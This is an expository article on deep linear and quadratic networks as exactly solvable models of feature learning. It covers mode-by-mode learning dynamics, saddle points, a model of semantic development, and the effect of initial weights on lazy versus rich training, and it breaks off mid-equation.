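# Deep linear networks and quadratic networks as solvable models of feature learning, and their limits

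## Solvable networks and the meaning of feature learning

Deep linear networks and quadratic networks are neural networks simple enough that theorists can describe their training with exact equations. A deep linear network has several layers of adjustable weights with no nonlinear operation between them. A quadratic network has a single hidden layer whose units square their input. Neither has much practical use, but theorists use them to study feature learning because their weights change during training, as they do in practical networks. Feature learning is the process by which a network comes to represent its inputs in a form that suits its task. How much theorists can learn about it from these networks depends on what the simplification removes and on what "feature learning" means, since researchers use the phrase in at least three senses.

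### Networks and why their training is hard to analyse

A neural network turns an input x, a list of d numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into an output. Its first layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W, which has one row for each unit of the layer. Unit j takes the weighted sum w_j·x, where w_j is the j-th row, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to it, the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers that come out, one per unit, are the hidden representation of x, and the layer is a hidden layer because its values are neither the input nor the output. The readout weights a_j then combine them:

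f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x) + a_2 σ(w_2·x) + ⋯ + a_m σ(w_m·x).

Here m is the width, the number of hidden units. A deeper network feeds the hidden representation into another layer of the same kind before the readout.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, usually the average squared difference between the output and the correct label. Gradient descent does this in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit as the step size goes to zero, because a differential equation then describes the whole path of the weights.

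For ordinary linear regression, this path is easy to understand because the loss is convex. Halfway between any two settings of the weights, the loss is never higher than the average of its values at the two. Networks lose this property as soon as weights multiply each other. The smallest example is f(x) = a·w·x, where a and w are single numbers and the target is x. The loss is proportional to (1 − aw)², which is zero at a = w = 1 and at a = w = −1, but one at their midpoint, a = w = 0. The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves, although better weights lie on either side. Such a point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, is called a saddle point. Large networks have the same problem, but with many more weights. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width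 Quadratic Neural Networks*, name high dimension and non-convexity as the two main obstacles to a general theory of training.

### The two models

A deep linear network removes the activation function and keeps the layers:

f(x) = W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 x.

The matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so the output is linear in x and the network can represent nothing that linear regression cannot. It is not linear in the weights, however, and this changes the training. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, set the two side by side for a single input coordinate. If the correct coefficient is s and the input has unit variance, gradient flow on plain regression with coefficient θ gives

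dθ/dt = −(θ − s),

so the speed depends only on the remaining error. If a product ab takes the place of θ, the equations become

da/dt = −b(ab − s) and db/dt = −a(ab − s).

Each weight's rate of change now scales with the size of the other, so both weights change slowly while they are small and faster once they have grown.

The resulting non-convexity is mild. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the simplest linear network as its toy example of a non-convex problem in which every local minimum is global. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proves the same at any depth, for every convex differentiable loss, if the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or all at least as wide as the output. Saddle points remain, and *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) shows in experiments that the loss flattens near them much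 as it does in nonlinear networks.

Nam and colleagues conclude from cases like these that theorists should study layered linear models first, and add activation functions only after fully exploring the limits of the linear ones. They concede that some phenomena may need a nonlinear activation. That concession matters for feature learning because many features people care about are not linear functions of the input.

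A quadratic network puts one nonlinearity back:

f(x) = a_1 (w_1·x)² + a_2 (w_2·x)² + ⋯ + a_m (w_m·x)².

Expanding the squares gives f(x) = xᵀSx, where S is the d-by-d matrix a_1 w_1w_1ᵀ + ⋯ + a_m w_mw_mᵀ. The output is linear in S, though not in x or the hidden weights, and most exact results on quadratic networks use this fact. However, the network can represent only quadratic forms in x. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with equal positive readout weights, at least d hidden units and a constant subtracted from each square so that its average is zero. Any part of the target that involves higher powers of the input acts as noise for such a network.

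Both models call for a little matrix algebra. Every matrix M is a sum of simple pieces,

M = s_1 u_1v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2v_2ᵀ + ⋯,

in which the v_i are perpendicular input directions of length one, the u_i are perpendicular output directions of length one, and the singular values s_i are strengths that are never negative. The matrix sends v_i to s_i u_i. Its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. For a deep linear network the important matrix is the correlation between inputs and outputs, the average of yxᵀ over the data, and each of its singular directions is a mode of the task, with strength s. A symmetric matrix such as S has a simpler form, in which input and output directions coincide:

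S = λ_1 q_1q_1ᵀ + λ_2 q_2q_2ᵀ + ⋯.

The q_i are eigenvectors and the λ_i are eigenvalues, which can be negative. If no eigenvalue is negative, the matrix is positive semidefinite. S is always positive semidefinite when the readout weights are equal and positive.

### An example with signs

Let each input coordinate be +1 or −1, independently with equal probability, and let the target be the product x_1x_2. A linear predictor can use x_1 only if x_1 correlates with the target, but the average of x_1·(x_1x_2) is the average of x_2, which is zero. The same holds for x_2, and the target's average is also zero. The best linear predictor is therefore the constant zero, and adding more linear layers does not improve on it.

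A quadratic network with two hidden units represents the target exactly:

x_1x_2 = ((x_1 + x_2)/2)² − ((x_1 − x_2)/2)².

The hidden representation is (1, 0) when the signs agree and (0, 1) when they differ. A weighted sum of the hidden units, with readout weights +1 and −1, therefore distinguishes the two cases, which no weighted sum of the inputs can do. The matrix S has eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, and the weight vectors of the two hidden units point along its eigenvectors.

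The quadratic network also fails if the target has a third factor, as in x_1x_2x_3. A quadratic predictor can use a constant, the single coordinates and the products of two coordinates (the squares all equal one). Each of these has zero correlation with the target. For instance, the average of x_1x_2·(x_1x_2x_3) is the average of x_3, which is zero. So the best quadratic predictor is again zero. Both calculations are instances of a general fact. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states as a theorem that the products of distinct sign coordinates, including the empty product 1, form an orthonormal basis for all functions of the signs. Different products are therefore uncorrelated, and a predictor that lacks the target product gains nothing from the others.

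A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. For the product of two signs in d dimensions, *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that a quadratic network of constant width does learn the task, using a number of examples proportional to d and about log d large gradient steps. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent a product of any number of signs, since the product depends only on how many of them are negative. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that once the product has enough factors, training such a network by gradient descent with small random perturbations produces nothing meaningful.

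### Models with fixed features

A kernel model is the natural contrast to a network that learns its features. It computes a list of features φ_1(x), φ_2(x), … that do not change in training, and fits only their coefficients:

f(x) = c_1 φ_1(x) + c_2 φ_2(x) + ⋯.

The name comes from the kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs by summing the products of their features. Because the output is linear in the coefficients, the squared loss is convex, and theorists know a lot about the solution.

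Neural networks yield two such models. A random-feature model leaves the hidden weights at their random starting values and trains only the readout weights. A linearised network, or neural tangent model, replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights, so its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. Very wide networks with the usual random start behave almost exactly like their linearised versions, which is the extreme case of lazy training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes deep linear and linearised networks as opposite simplifications: a deep linear network is linear in the data and nonlinear in the weights, and a linearised network is the reverse. A quadratic network is nonlinear in both, which is much of its appeal.

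*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) measures how much error results from keeping features fixed. It compares random features, linearisation and full training for quadratic networks learning a quadratic target from unlimited Gaussian data. The results are simplest for a target that squares the input's component along one direction and subtracts the average. When the input dimension d is large and the network has d/2 hidden units, random features with no preferred direction explain essentially none of the target's variance, while the linearised network leaves a quarter of it unexplained. The linearised network's starting weights span a random subspace of dimension d/2, so half of the target direction's squared length lies outside it, and the error is the square of that fraction. Full training brings the error to zero because it can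 turn a hidden unit towards the target direction. For a general positive semidefinite target, a fully trained network with m hidden units fits the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

In this comparison, the advantage over linearisation disappears once the network has at least as many hidden units as input dimensions, because the starting weights then span the whole space and the linearised network also reaches zero error. Ghorbani and colleagues expect a gap to persist at larger widths for targets of higher degree, but this cannot be tested with a quadratic network.

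### Three meanings of "learning features"

To judge whether a network has learned the right features, one needs to know what those features are. Theorists therefore generate the data with a second network, often called the teacher, which has fixed weights and labels each input, perhaps with some noise. The trained network, or student, often has the same architecture but is trained only on the inputs and labels. Researchers can then compare the two networks' hidden weights as well as their outputs. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this setup is artificial, but argues that neural networks can approximate very general functions, so a theory of learning from neural network teachers applies widely. This argument is weaker for linear and quadratic teachers, which cannot approximate such general functions.

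In its weakest sense, feature learning means that **the hidden representation changes**. Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning "much debated" but report agreement that, at minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must move away from their starting values. Kernel models, in which "no features are learned, they are only used" (*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, 2026), fail this condition even when their features happen to suit the task perfectly.

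However, a change in features is weak evidence that they have become more useful. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on randomly shuffled ones, from which nothing general can be learned. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the amount by which the tangent features changed did not distinguish the two cases. On a synthetic task it did, but rescaling the network's output erased the difference and barely changed the test error. It is therefore safer to require that the change depend on the task, and to measure separately whether it improves predictions.

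In a stronger sense, feature learning means that **the network finds the relevant subspace**. Many targets depend on x only through a few directions, and a network can concentrate its hidden weights on their span. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) measure the alignment of each target direction by the squared length of its projection onto the span of the trained weights, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

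A network can find the subspace without any single unit matching a single target direction. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, trained ReLU networks on a target that multiplies x_2 by a smooth, ReLU-like function of x_1. Averaged over fifty random starts, alignment between the plane of x_1 and x_2 and the directions to which the network's output was most sensitive rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates. The loss hardly changed in that time, yet refitting only the readout weights on the existing hidden units cut the error from 0.829 at the start to 0.455. The hidden units had therefore learned useful features before the network's output reflected them. But the units pointed in directions that mixed x_1 and x_2.

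In the most demanding sense of feature learning, **the network recovers the target's weights**. Individual hidden units align with individual units of the target, which physicists call specialisation. Simon and colleagues reproduce a small example with 200 ReLU units, a three-unit target and two-dimensional inputs. When they multiplied the network's output by a small factor, the hidden weights grew and gathered around the three target directions. With a large factor, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

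Barbier and colleagues base their terms on this last sense. In the target-network setting, weak feature learning means that the network adapts to the task while its hidden weights have zero overlap with the target's. Strong feature learning means that it recovers the target's weights. "Zero" refers to the limit of large networks, and a network can have zero overlap even when it has found the right subspace. Suppose the target has 100 perpendicular hidden directions of equal length, and the trained network's directions are a random rotation of them within their span. The two sets span the same space, but a typical overlap between one trained unit and one target unit is about 0.1, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of units grows.

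Both solvable models fall short of this standard. According to Barbier and colleagues, deep linear networks are capable of only weak forms of feature learning because they can represent few functions. Quadratic networks fall short because, in the setting that Barbier and colleagues study, with random Gaussian target weights, the individual weights cannot be recovered from any amount of data. The labels depend on those weights only through a matrix that such a rotation leaves unchanged. The ambiguity does not affect prediction, since a quadratic network with the rotated weights gives the right output for every input.

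## A deep linear network that starts from small weights

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives an explicit formula for how a deep linear network's hidden representation changes throughout training when its weights start small. In this solution, the network learns the modes of its task one after another, strongest first, with long periods of little progress in between.

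### From matrices to separate modes

Take a network with two weight matrices, f(x) = W_2W_1x, and train it by gradient flow on half the average squared error. Write C for the input-output correlation and Q for the input correlation (the average of xxᵀ). The weights then follow

τ dW_1/dt = W_2ᵀ(C − W_2W_1Q) and τ dW_2/dt = (C − W_2W_1Q)W_1ᵀ,

where the time constant τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The data enter only through C and Q. Even so, these equations are hard to solve from an arbitrary start, because the rate of change of each matrix depends on the other and involves products of up to three weights.

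One of the three simplifications Saxe and colleagues make is to assume whitened inputs. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, removes correlations between input coordinates and gives them equal variance, so Q is the identity matrix. C, the sum of the modes s_i u_iv_iᵀ, then contains everything the network can learn from the data.

They also assume aligned starting weights. Each mode has a direction r_i of its own in the hidden layer, and these directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other:

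W_1 = a_1 r_1v_1ᵀ + a_2 r_2v_2ᵀ + ⋯ and W_2 = b_1 u_1r_1ᵀ + b_2 u_2r_2ᵀ + ⋯.

So W_1 sends the input direction v_i to r_i with weight a_i, and W_2 sends r_i on to the output direction u_i with weight b_i. In the product W_2W_1 the cross terms vanish, and what remains is a sum of the terms a_ib_i u_iv_iᵀ. The error C − W_2W_1 therefore has the same directions as C, with strengths s_i − a_ib_i. Multiplying it by W_2ᵀ gives a sum of terms b_i(s_i − a_ib_i) r_iv_iᵀ, which has the same form as W_1. Training thus changes the numbers a_i and b_i but never the directions, and each mode evolves as if the others did not exist:

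τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

These are the equations that the previous section gave for a single input coordinate, with one pair for every mode.

The last simplification is balance, a = b at the start. Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ, so their difference stays constant, and weights that start equal remain equal. Let u = ab be the strength that the network has so far given to the mode. (Without a subscript, u is a number and not an output direction.) Then

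τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Integrating gives the time that the mode needs to grow from u_0 to u,

t = (τ/2s) ln[u(s − u_0) / (u_0(s − u))],

and solving for u gives the full curve:

u(t) = s e^{2st/τ} / (e^{2st/τ} − 1 + s/u_0).

The curve is S-shaped because u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ while it is small, then levels off as it approaches s. The hidden representation's component along r_i is a_i(v_i·x), where a_i is the square root of the mode's current strength. The hidden layer therefore barely responds to an input direction until the network learns the corresponding mode.

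### Two modes worked out

Suppose a task has two modes with strengths 3 and 1, both starting at u = 0.001, and let τ = 1. The formula gives these times:

| Strength s | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

The network has nearly finished learning the strong mode before the weak one becomes noticeable. A single-layer linear model that starts near zero instead brings both modes to half their final strength at about t = 0.69, however strong each mode is.

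The loss of the two-layer network, apart from any error that no linear function can remove, is half the sum of the squared gaps between s and u. It starts near 5 and stays there until the strong mode starts to grow quickly. Between t = 0.97 and t = 1.70 it falls from about 4.1 to 0.5. It then falls more slowly and is still 0.41 at t = 2.35, before the growth of the weak mode brings it down to zero.

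Smaller starting weights make the plateaus longer. If both modes start at one millionth, the strong mode reaches half strength at about t = 2.49 and the weak one at about t = 6.91. Their rises from 10% to 90% still take 0.73 and 2.20, because this interval does not depend on u_0. The supplement to *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), a preprint by the same three authors, proves in general that the transition takes up a vanishing fraction of the total training time as the starting strength goes to zero, so the drops look sudden only in comparison with the plateaus before them.

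### What depth changes

With L weight matrices, an aligned start gives each mode L numbers, one per matrix, whose product is its strength. If all of them start at the same value a, then u = a^L and τ da/dt = a^{L−1}(s − u). The chain rule gives

τ du/dt = L u^{2−2/L}(s − u).

Setting L = 1 recovers the single-layer model, and L = 2 the equation above. The exponent of u, which matters most when u is near zero, is 0 for one matrix, 1 for two and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as depth increases. With two matrices, a small strength grows exponentially, so the delay before learning depends only on the logarithm of u_0. With three or more, a small strength grows more slowly, and the delay increases as a power of 1/u_0. In the example with u_0 = 0.001, adding a third matrix moves the half-strength times to about 3.14 and 9.14, nearly tripling the gap between the modes.

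Under gradient flow, the factor L in front implies that a very deep network trains in almost no time. But gradient descent takes finite steps, and Saxe and colleagues estimate that the best learning rate shrinks as 1/L. After this correction, the number of steps approaches a finite limit as depth grows. The limit exceeds the two-matrix figure by an amount proportional to s/u_0, which is still a long delay if the starting strength is small.

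Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using fifteen networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices. Each network had hidden layers of 1,000 units and an aligned start with u_0 = 0.001, and they chose the fastest of twenty learning rates for each depth. Training time levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/L. This result depends on the initial weights. Training time grew with depth when they drew the weights independently at random, at a scale that preserves the average size of signals, but not when they used random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every signal exactly.

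### The landscape behind the plateaus

Each plateau is a stretch of training near a saddle point. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik analyzed the loss landscape for two weight matrices in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989). As Saxe and colleagues restate the result, wherever the gradient is zero, the network has learned some modes completely and the rest not at all. All of these points are saddles except those where the network has learned the strongest modes, as many as the hidden layer can represent. Every local minimum is therefore global, even when the hidden layer is narrow, and with k hidden units the best solution is the closest rank-k approximation to C.

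*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys later results for deeper networks. It assumes that every hidden layer has at least as many units as the output and that the modes have distinct, nonzero strengths. The loss at a point of zero gradient is then half the sum of the squared strengths of the modes not yet learned. In the two-mode example, the possible values are 5 with nothing learned, 4.5 with only the weak mode, 0.5 with only the strong mode, and 0 with both. When both modes start equally small, training passes near the saddles with loss 5 and 0.5 on its way to 0, but never near the saddle with loss 4.5.

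Saddles also differ in how easy they are to leave. At a strict saddle the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, whereas at a non-strict saddle any descent comes only from terms above second order. For a single mode and two matrices, the loss near zero is approximately s²/2 − s·ab, which curves downwards along a = b. Adding a third matrix with weight c changes this to s²/2 − s·abc, which is flat to second order. This is why the third matrix lengthened the wait so much in the example.

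According to Wendin and Altafini, a saddle at which the network has learned a weaker mode but missed a stronger one is always strict. Non-strict saddles occur only where the network has learned the strongest modes in order (or none), and gradient flow from small, nearly balanced weights passes these saddles on its way. They make success harder to guarantee because gradient flow always converges to some point of zero gradient, and the existing theorems that gradient methods avoid saddles from almost every start cover only strict ones.

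### A model of how children learn concepts

Psychologists have long reported that children learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and that their understanding sometimes reorganises abruptly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) uses the two-matrix solution to explain these findings. The paper's network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as being able to fly.

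One of their small datasets has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties. All items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one property of its own. Up to a common scale, the singular values are √7, √3, 1 and 1. The strongest mode treats all items alike. The next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. If all modes start equally small, a deep linear network therefore learns to distinguish animals from plants before it learns to distinguish a canary from a salmon.

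In the same example, the network temporarily makes an error that nothing in its data supports, predicting to some degree that a salmon can fly. This prediction is a sum of contributions from the modes. With 1 for "can fly" and 0 for "cannot", the mode common to all items eventually contributes 1/4, the animal–plant mode another 1/4, and the bird–fish mode −1/2. When the transitions are well separated, the prediction rises to 1/4, then to 1/2, and falls back to zero only when the network learns to distinguish birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues relate this to children who believe that worms have bones. In a single-layer model that starts from zero, all modes grow in proportion, so the three contributions always cancel and the error never occurs.

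*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* obtains a more general result by generating hierarchical data from a tree. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 with equal probability and flips with a small probability along every branch. The items are the leaves, so items with a more recent common ancestor share more properties. The singular vectors of such data follow the branches of the tree, and broader distinctions have larger singular values. The paper adds that if every branch splits into the same number of parts, the learning time grows exponentially with each level down the tree.

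The study accounts for several other findings:

- **Typicality.** People recognise a sparrow as a bird faster than a penguin. In the model, an item's typicality is its component along the singular vector for the distinction, and more typical items produce larger outputs.
- **Narrowing generalisation.** Told that a pine has some new property, younger children extend it to distant relatives and older children only to close ones. The network extends the property to other items in proportion to the similarity of their hidden representations, and these grow apart during training.
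- **Coherence.** Some categories, such as dogs, are easier to learn than others, such as blue things. For a category hidden among unrelated items and properties, Saxe and colleagues derive a single number that determines how well the network recovers it. The number increases with the size of the category and with how reliably its members share properties, and at or below a threshold of 1 the network does not recover the category at all.

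They illustrate the coherence threshold with a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and say it is easily learned when the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. That seems too strong, because the coherence is then about 1.26, and the preprint's formula gives a squared overlap of only about 0.19 between the learned and true property vectors (1 would be perfect recovery).

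The comparison with the single-layer model shows convincingly that depth alone can produce abrupt stages and temporary false beliefs, without nonlinear units or any change in the environment. But the model matches data on child development only qualitatively, and its order of learning comes from the statistics of artificial datasets. For example, if members of different mid-level categories have opposite properties, a mid-level distinction can have the largest singular value, and the network then learns it first. Predicting what a child learns first would require measuring the statistics of the child's experience. Saxe and colleagues write that the phenomena their linear model captures "barely scratch the surface of semantic cognition", and they list causal reasoning and dependence on context among the phenomena that need nonlinear processing.

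### What happens when the assumptions fail

The mode equation assumes squared loss, small steps, whitened inputs, and starting weights that are aligned, balanced and small. The step-size condition is the easiest to meet. If the network updates its weights after every example, the learning rate must be well below 1/(s_1P), where s_1 is the largest strength and P is the number of examples.

Saxe and colleagues show that the inputs don't have to be whitened. The modes still evolve independently if the inputs vary along the same axes v_i as the task, even if the variances along those axes differ. For a mode with input variance q, the equation becomes τ du/dt = 2u(s − qu), so early growth still depends on s, but the final strength is s/q. If the axes differ, the modes interact and the solution no longer applies.

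Random starting weights are not aligned, so the modes initially compete for directions in the hidden layer, which pushes those directions apart until they are perpendicular. In simulations with 32 items and 1,000 properties from a five-level tree, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula closely tracked linear networks that started from small random weights, although competition delayed learning somewhat. The formula also roughly matched a network with a nonlinear activation on this task, but they warn that this may not hold for other tasks.

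Wendin and Altafini find that gradient flow preserves the full alignment that Saxe and colleagues assume, in which the layers match both each other and the modes of the task. It generally does not preserve alignment if the layers match only each other. However, layers that start from small random weights tend to align during training if the strengths of the modes are well separated. In simulations with five weight matrices, alignment was good when neighbouring strengths differed by 1.5. When two strengths differed by only 0.1, the layers moved out of alignment as the network learned the second of the two modes. The singular directions for those two modes then mixed with each other but stayed nearly perpendicular to the rest.

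The strongest mode is learned first only if the modes start at similar strengths. Wendin and Altafini give an example with aligned and balanced weights in which unequal starts break this order. The mode equation can be used to calculate how unequal the starts must be for two modes with target strengths 3 and 1 to reach half their targets at the same time. If the stronger mode starts at one millionth, the weaker one must start about 7,000 times larger in a network with two matrices, but only about 25 times larger with three. Greater depth therefore sharpens the separation between modes that start equal, but makes their order more sensitive to differences at the start. Wendin and Altafini say it is still unclear whether modes are always learned one at a time when they interact.

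Exact balance matters less when the starting weights are small. The difference a² − b² keeps its small initial value while both weights grow, so it soon becomes negligible, and the learning time remains roughly proportional to 1/s. If the weights start exactly equal in size but opposite in sign (a = −b), both shrink to zero and the network ends at the saddle, but a random start almost never satisfies this condition. With large starting weights, the network no longer learns the modes one at a time. In Wendin and Altafini's simulations, it learned all modes together and much faster.

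## How initial weights shape the hidden representation of a linear network

Two-layer linear networks with enough hidden units all compute the same function if they reach the lowest loss on whitened data. Their hidden representations can still differ greatly, because the loss depends only on the product of the weight matrices. Under gradient flow, the initial weights determine which representation a network ends with.

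### One function, many representations

Let G be any invertible matrix with one row and one column per hidden unit. If GW_1 replaces W_1 and W_2G⁻¹ replaces W_2, the product stays the same:

W_2G⁻¹GW_1 = W_2W_1.

The output is therefore unchanged for every input, but the hidden representation of x is now GW_1x instead of W_1x.

Suppose a network with two hidden units reproduces its input, and both weight matrices are the identity. A canary, with input (1, 0), and a salmon, with input (0, 1), then have perpendicular hidden representations. If the first matrix is instead G, with rows (1, 0.99) and (0, 0.1), and the second is the inverse of G, the hidden representations become (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.1), which are nearly parallel (their cosine is 0.995). The network still reproduces both inputs exactly, but its second layer now has weights as large as 10.

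If G is a rotation (here including reflections), it changes how each unit responds but preserves all lengths and angles. It therefore doesn't change the similarity matrix, which contains the inner products between the hidden representations of all pairs of inputs. The entry for inputs x and x′ is xᵀW_1ᵀW_1x′, so W_1ᵀW_1 determines the whole matrix.

### What gradient flow conserves

Write E = C − W_2W_1Q for the error term in the training equations of the previous section. The product rule gives

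τ d(W_1W_1ᵀ)/dt = W_2ᵀEW_1ᵀ + W_1EᵀW_2.

The derivative of W_2ᵀW_2 consists of the same two terms, so the difference

D = W_1W_1ᵀ − W_2ᵀW_2

stays constant throughout training, whatever the data. This extends to whole matrices the constant difference a² − b² found earlier for a single mode. Most choices of G change D, so gradient flow cannot reach most of the networks that compute the same function.

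If the starting weights are small, D is close to zero. Suppose it is exactly zero, and let M = W_2W_1 be the learned product. Then

MᵀM = W_1ᵀW_2ᵀW_2W_1 = W_1ᵀW_1W_1ᵀW_1 = (W_1ᵀW_1)².

A positive semidefinite matrix has only one positive semidefinite square root, so M determines W_1ᵀW_1 and therefore the similarity matrix. In terms of the modes, W_1ᵀW_1 = s_1v_1v_1ᵀ + s_2v_2v_2ᵀ + ⋯. M leaves only a rotation of the hidden layer undetermined, and that rotation depends on the specific initial weights.

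### Lazy and rich training with one hidden unit

Take again the network with a single weight in each layer, f(x) = w_2w_1x, with target w_2w_1 = 1 and an input of unit variance. The product u = w_2w_1 follows

τ du/dt = (w_1² + w_2²)(1 − u).

The factor w_1² + w_2² is the tangent kernel at x = 1, the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Since w_1² − w_2² is constant and u ends at 1, the final weights follow from the starting ones. Here are four cases with τ = 1:

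| Start (w_1, w_2) | w_1² − w_2² | End (w_1, w_2) | Tangent kernel | Time to within 10% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 100 | (10.0005, 0.1) | 100 → 100.02 | 0.023 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0.0002 → 2 | 5.7 |
| (0, 10) | −100 | (0.1, 10.0005) | 100 → 100.02 | 0.023 |
| (10, 10) | 0 | (1, 1) | 200 → 2 | 1.2 |

Training from (10, 0) is lazy. The hidden weight barely moves, and the error shrinks exponentially at an almost constant rate, as it would in a linearised network. Training from (0.01, 0.01) is rich, because the hidden weight grows a hundredfold and the kernel grows ten-thousandfold.

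The other two starts show that the size of the initial weights alone does not determine how the hidden representation changes. The weights at (10, 10) are large but balanced, and the network ends with the same hidden weight as from the small start. From (0, 10), the kernel changes as little as in the lazy case, but the hidden unit begins to respond to the input only during training, so the hidden representation can change even when the kernel stays constant.

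With more than one input, a hidden unit can also point in the wrong direction. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve a network with one hidden unit and several inputs, f(x) = a(w·x). Suppose the target coefficients form a vector of length one, a starts at zero, and w has length 10 and lies at 45 degrees to that vector. The readout weight a adjusts almost at once, at a rate of about 100, which removes half of the error. Removing the other half requires w to turn, which happens at a rate proportional to 1/100. By their equation, removing 99% of the error takes about 230 time units. In what Kunin and colleagues call delayed rich training, the kernel hardly changes while the network fits what it can with its existing feature, then changes substantially later.

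If a starts at 10 and w is tiny, w turns towards the target almost immediately, but the kernel stays nearly constant because a² dominates it. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit that turns also changes which inputs activate it, so large readout weights can speed up rich training. In linear networks, by contrast, Kunin and colleagues find rapid rich training only from balanced initial weights.

### Exact solutions for broader starts

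The solution in the previous section assumed that the starting weights were aligned with the modes of the task. Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, drop this assumption for two-layer networks. They track the matrices W_1ᵀW_1, W_2W_1 and W_2W_2ᵀ instead of the weights. Together, these matrices obey a matrix Riccati equation, a type of quadratic differential equation that Kenji Fukumizu had already solved for this purpose in 1998. Their version still requires whitened inputs, D = 0, a starting product W_2W_1 of full rank, and that a certain matrix built from the starting weights and the task be invertible.

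Under these conditions the network always reaches the task-specific W_1ᵀW_1 derived above, even from large weights. Braun, Dominé and colleagues illustrate this with a hierarchy of living things. Networks that started from small random weights, large random weights and large balanced weights all learned the same function. Both sets of large weights gave fast, exponential learning, but only the balanced weights produced the same similarity matrix as the small weights. A network can therefore learn quickly, without plateaus, and still form a representation that reflects the task.

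Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extend the solution to starts where D is a multiple of the identity, D = δI. (They use the opposite sign.) The first layer is larger if δ is positive and the second if δ is negative. If the start is also aligned, the strength u of a mode follows

τ du/dt = √(δ² + 4u²) · (s − u).

When δ = 0, this is the earlier mode equation. When |δ| is much larger than the strengths, the square root is close to |δ|, and all modes approach their targets exponentially at the same rate. In the earlier example with strengths 3 and 1, both modes reach half strength at about t = 0.035 if |δ| = 20.

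The sign of δ affects the hidden representation more than the learning curve. At the end of training, W_1ᵀW_1 gives each mode the weight (√(δ² + 4s²) + δ)/2. For the two modes this yields:

- 3 and 1 if δ = 0;
- 20.4 and 20.0 if δ = 20, so the hidden layer treats the modes almost alike;
- 0.44 and 0.05 if δ = −20, so the hidden representation is small but separates the modes even more sharply than a balanced one.

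Dominé and colleagues call the unbalanced cases semi-structured lazy training, because the kernel is nearly static while the smaller layer still adapts to the task. After training networks on the hierarchy, they taught them a new property of one item. Networks with a balanced start or a larger second layer extended the property along the hierarchy, but networks with a larger first layer did not.

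Imbalance also helps when a task reverses. If the one-unit network has learned w_1 = w_2 = 1 and the target changes to −1, training takes both weights to the saddle at zero, as it did for the exactly opposite weights in the previous section. If w_1² − w_2² is nonzero, the weights cannot both reach zero, because this difference cannot disappear during training. Dominé and colleagues prove that reversal succeeds in general when δ is nonzero.

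They argue that the condition is realistic because, under standard random initialization, each entry of D approaches the corresponding entry of a multiple of the identity as the layers widen. This argument is weaker than it sounds because D also gains more entries, and if all widths grow in proportion, its eigenvalues generally remain spread out instead of gathering around one value. The solution also requires the hidden layer to be exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and the output.

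### Alignment, disalignment and rescaling

Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, allow any width and any starting weights, but their inputs must all lie along one line. Let w contain each hidden unit's weight along that line and a the readout weights, so that the output for an input of length one is a·w. With equal learning rates and unit variance, gradient flow gives

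τ da/dt = e w and τ dw/dt = e a,

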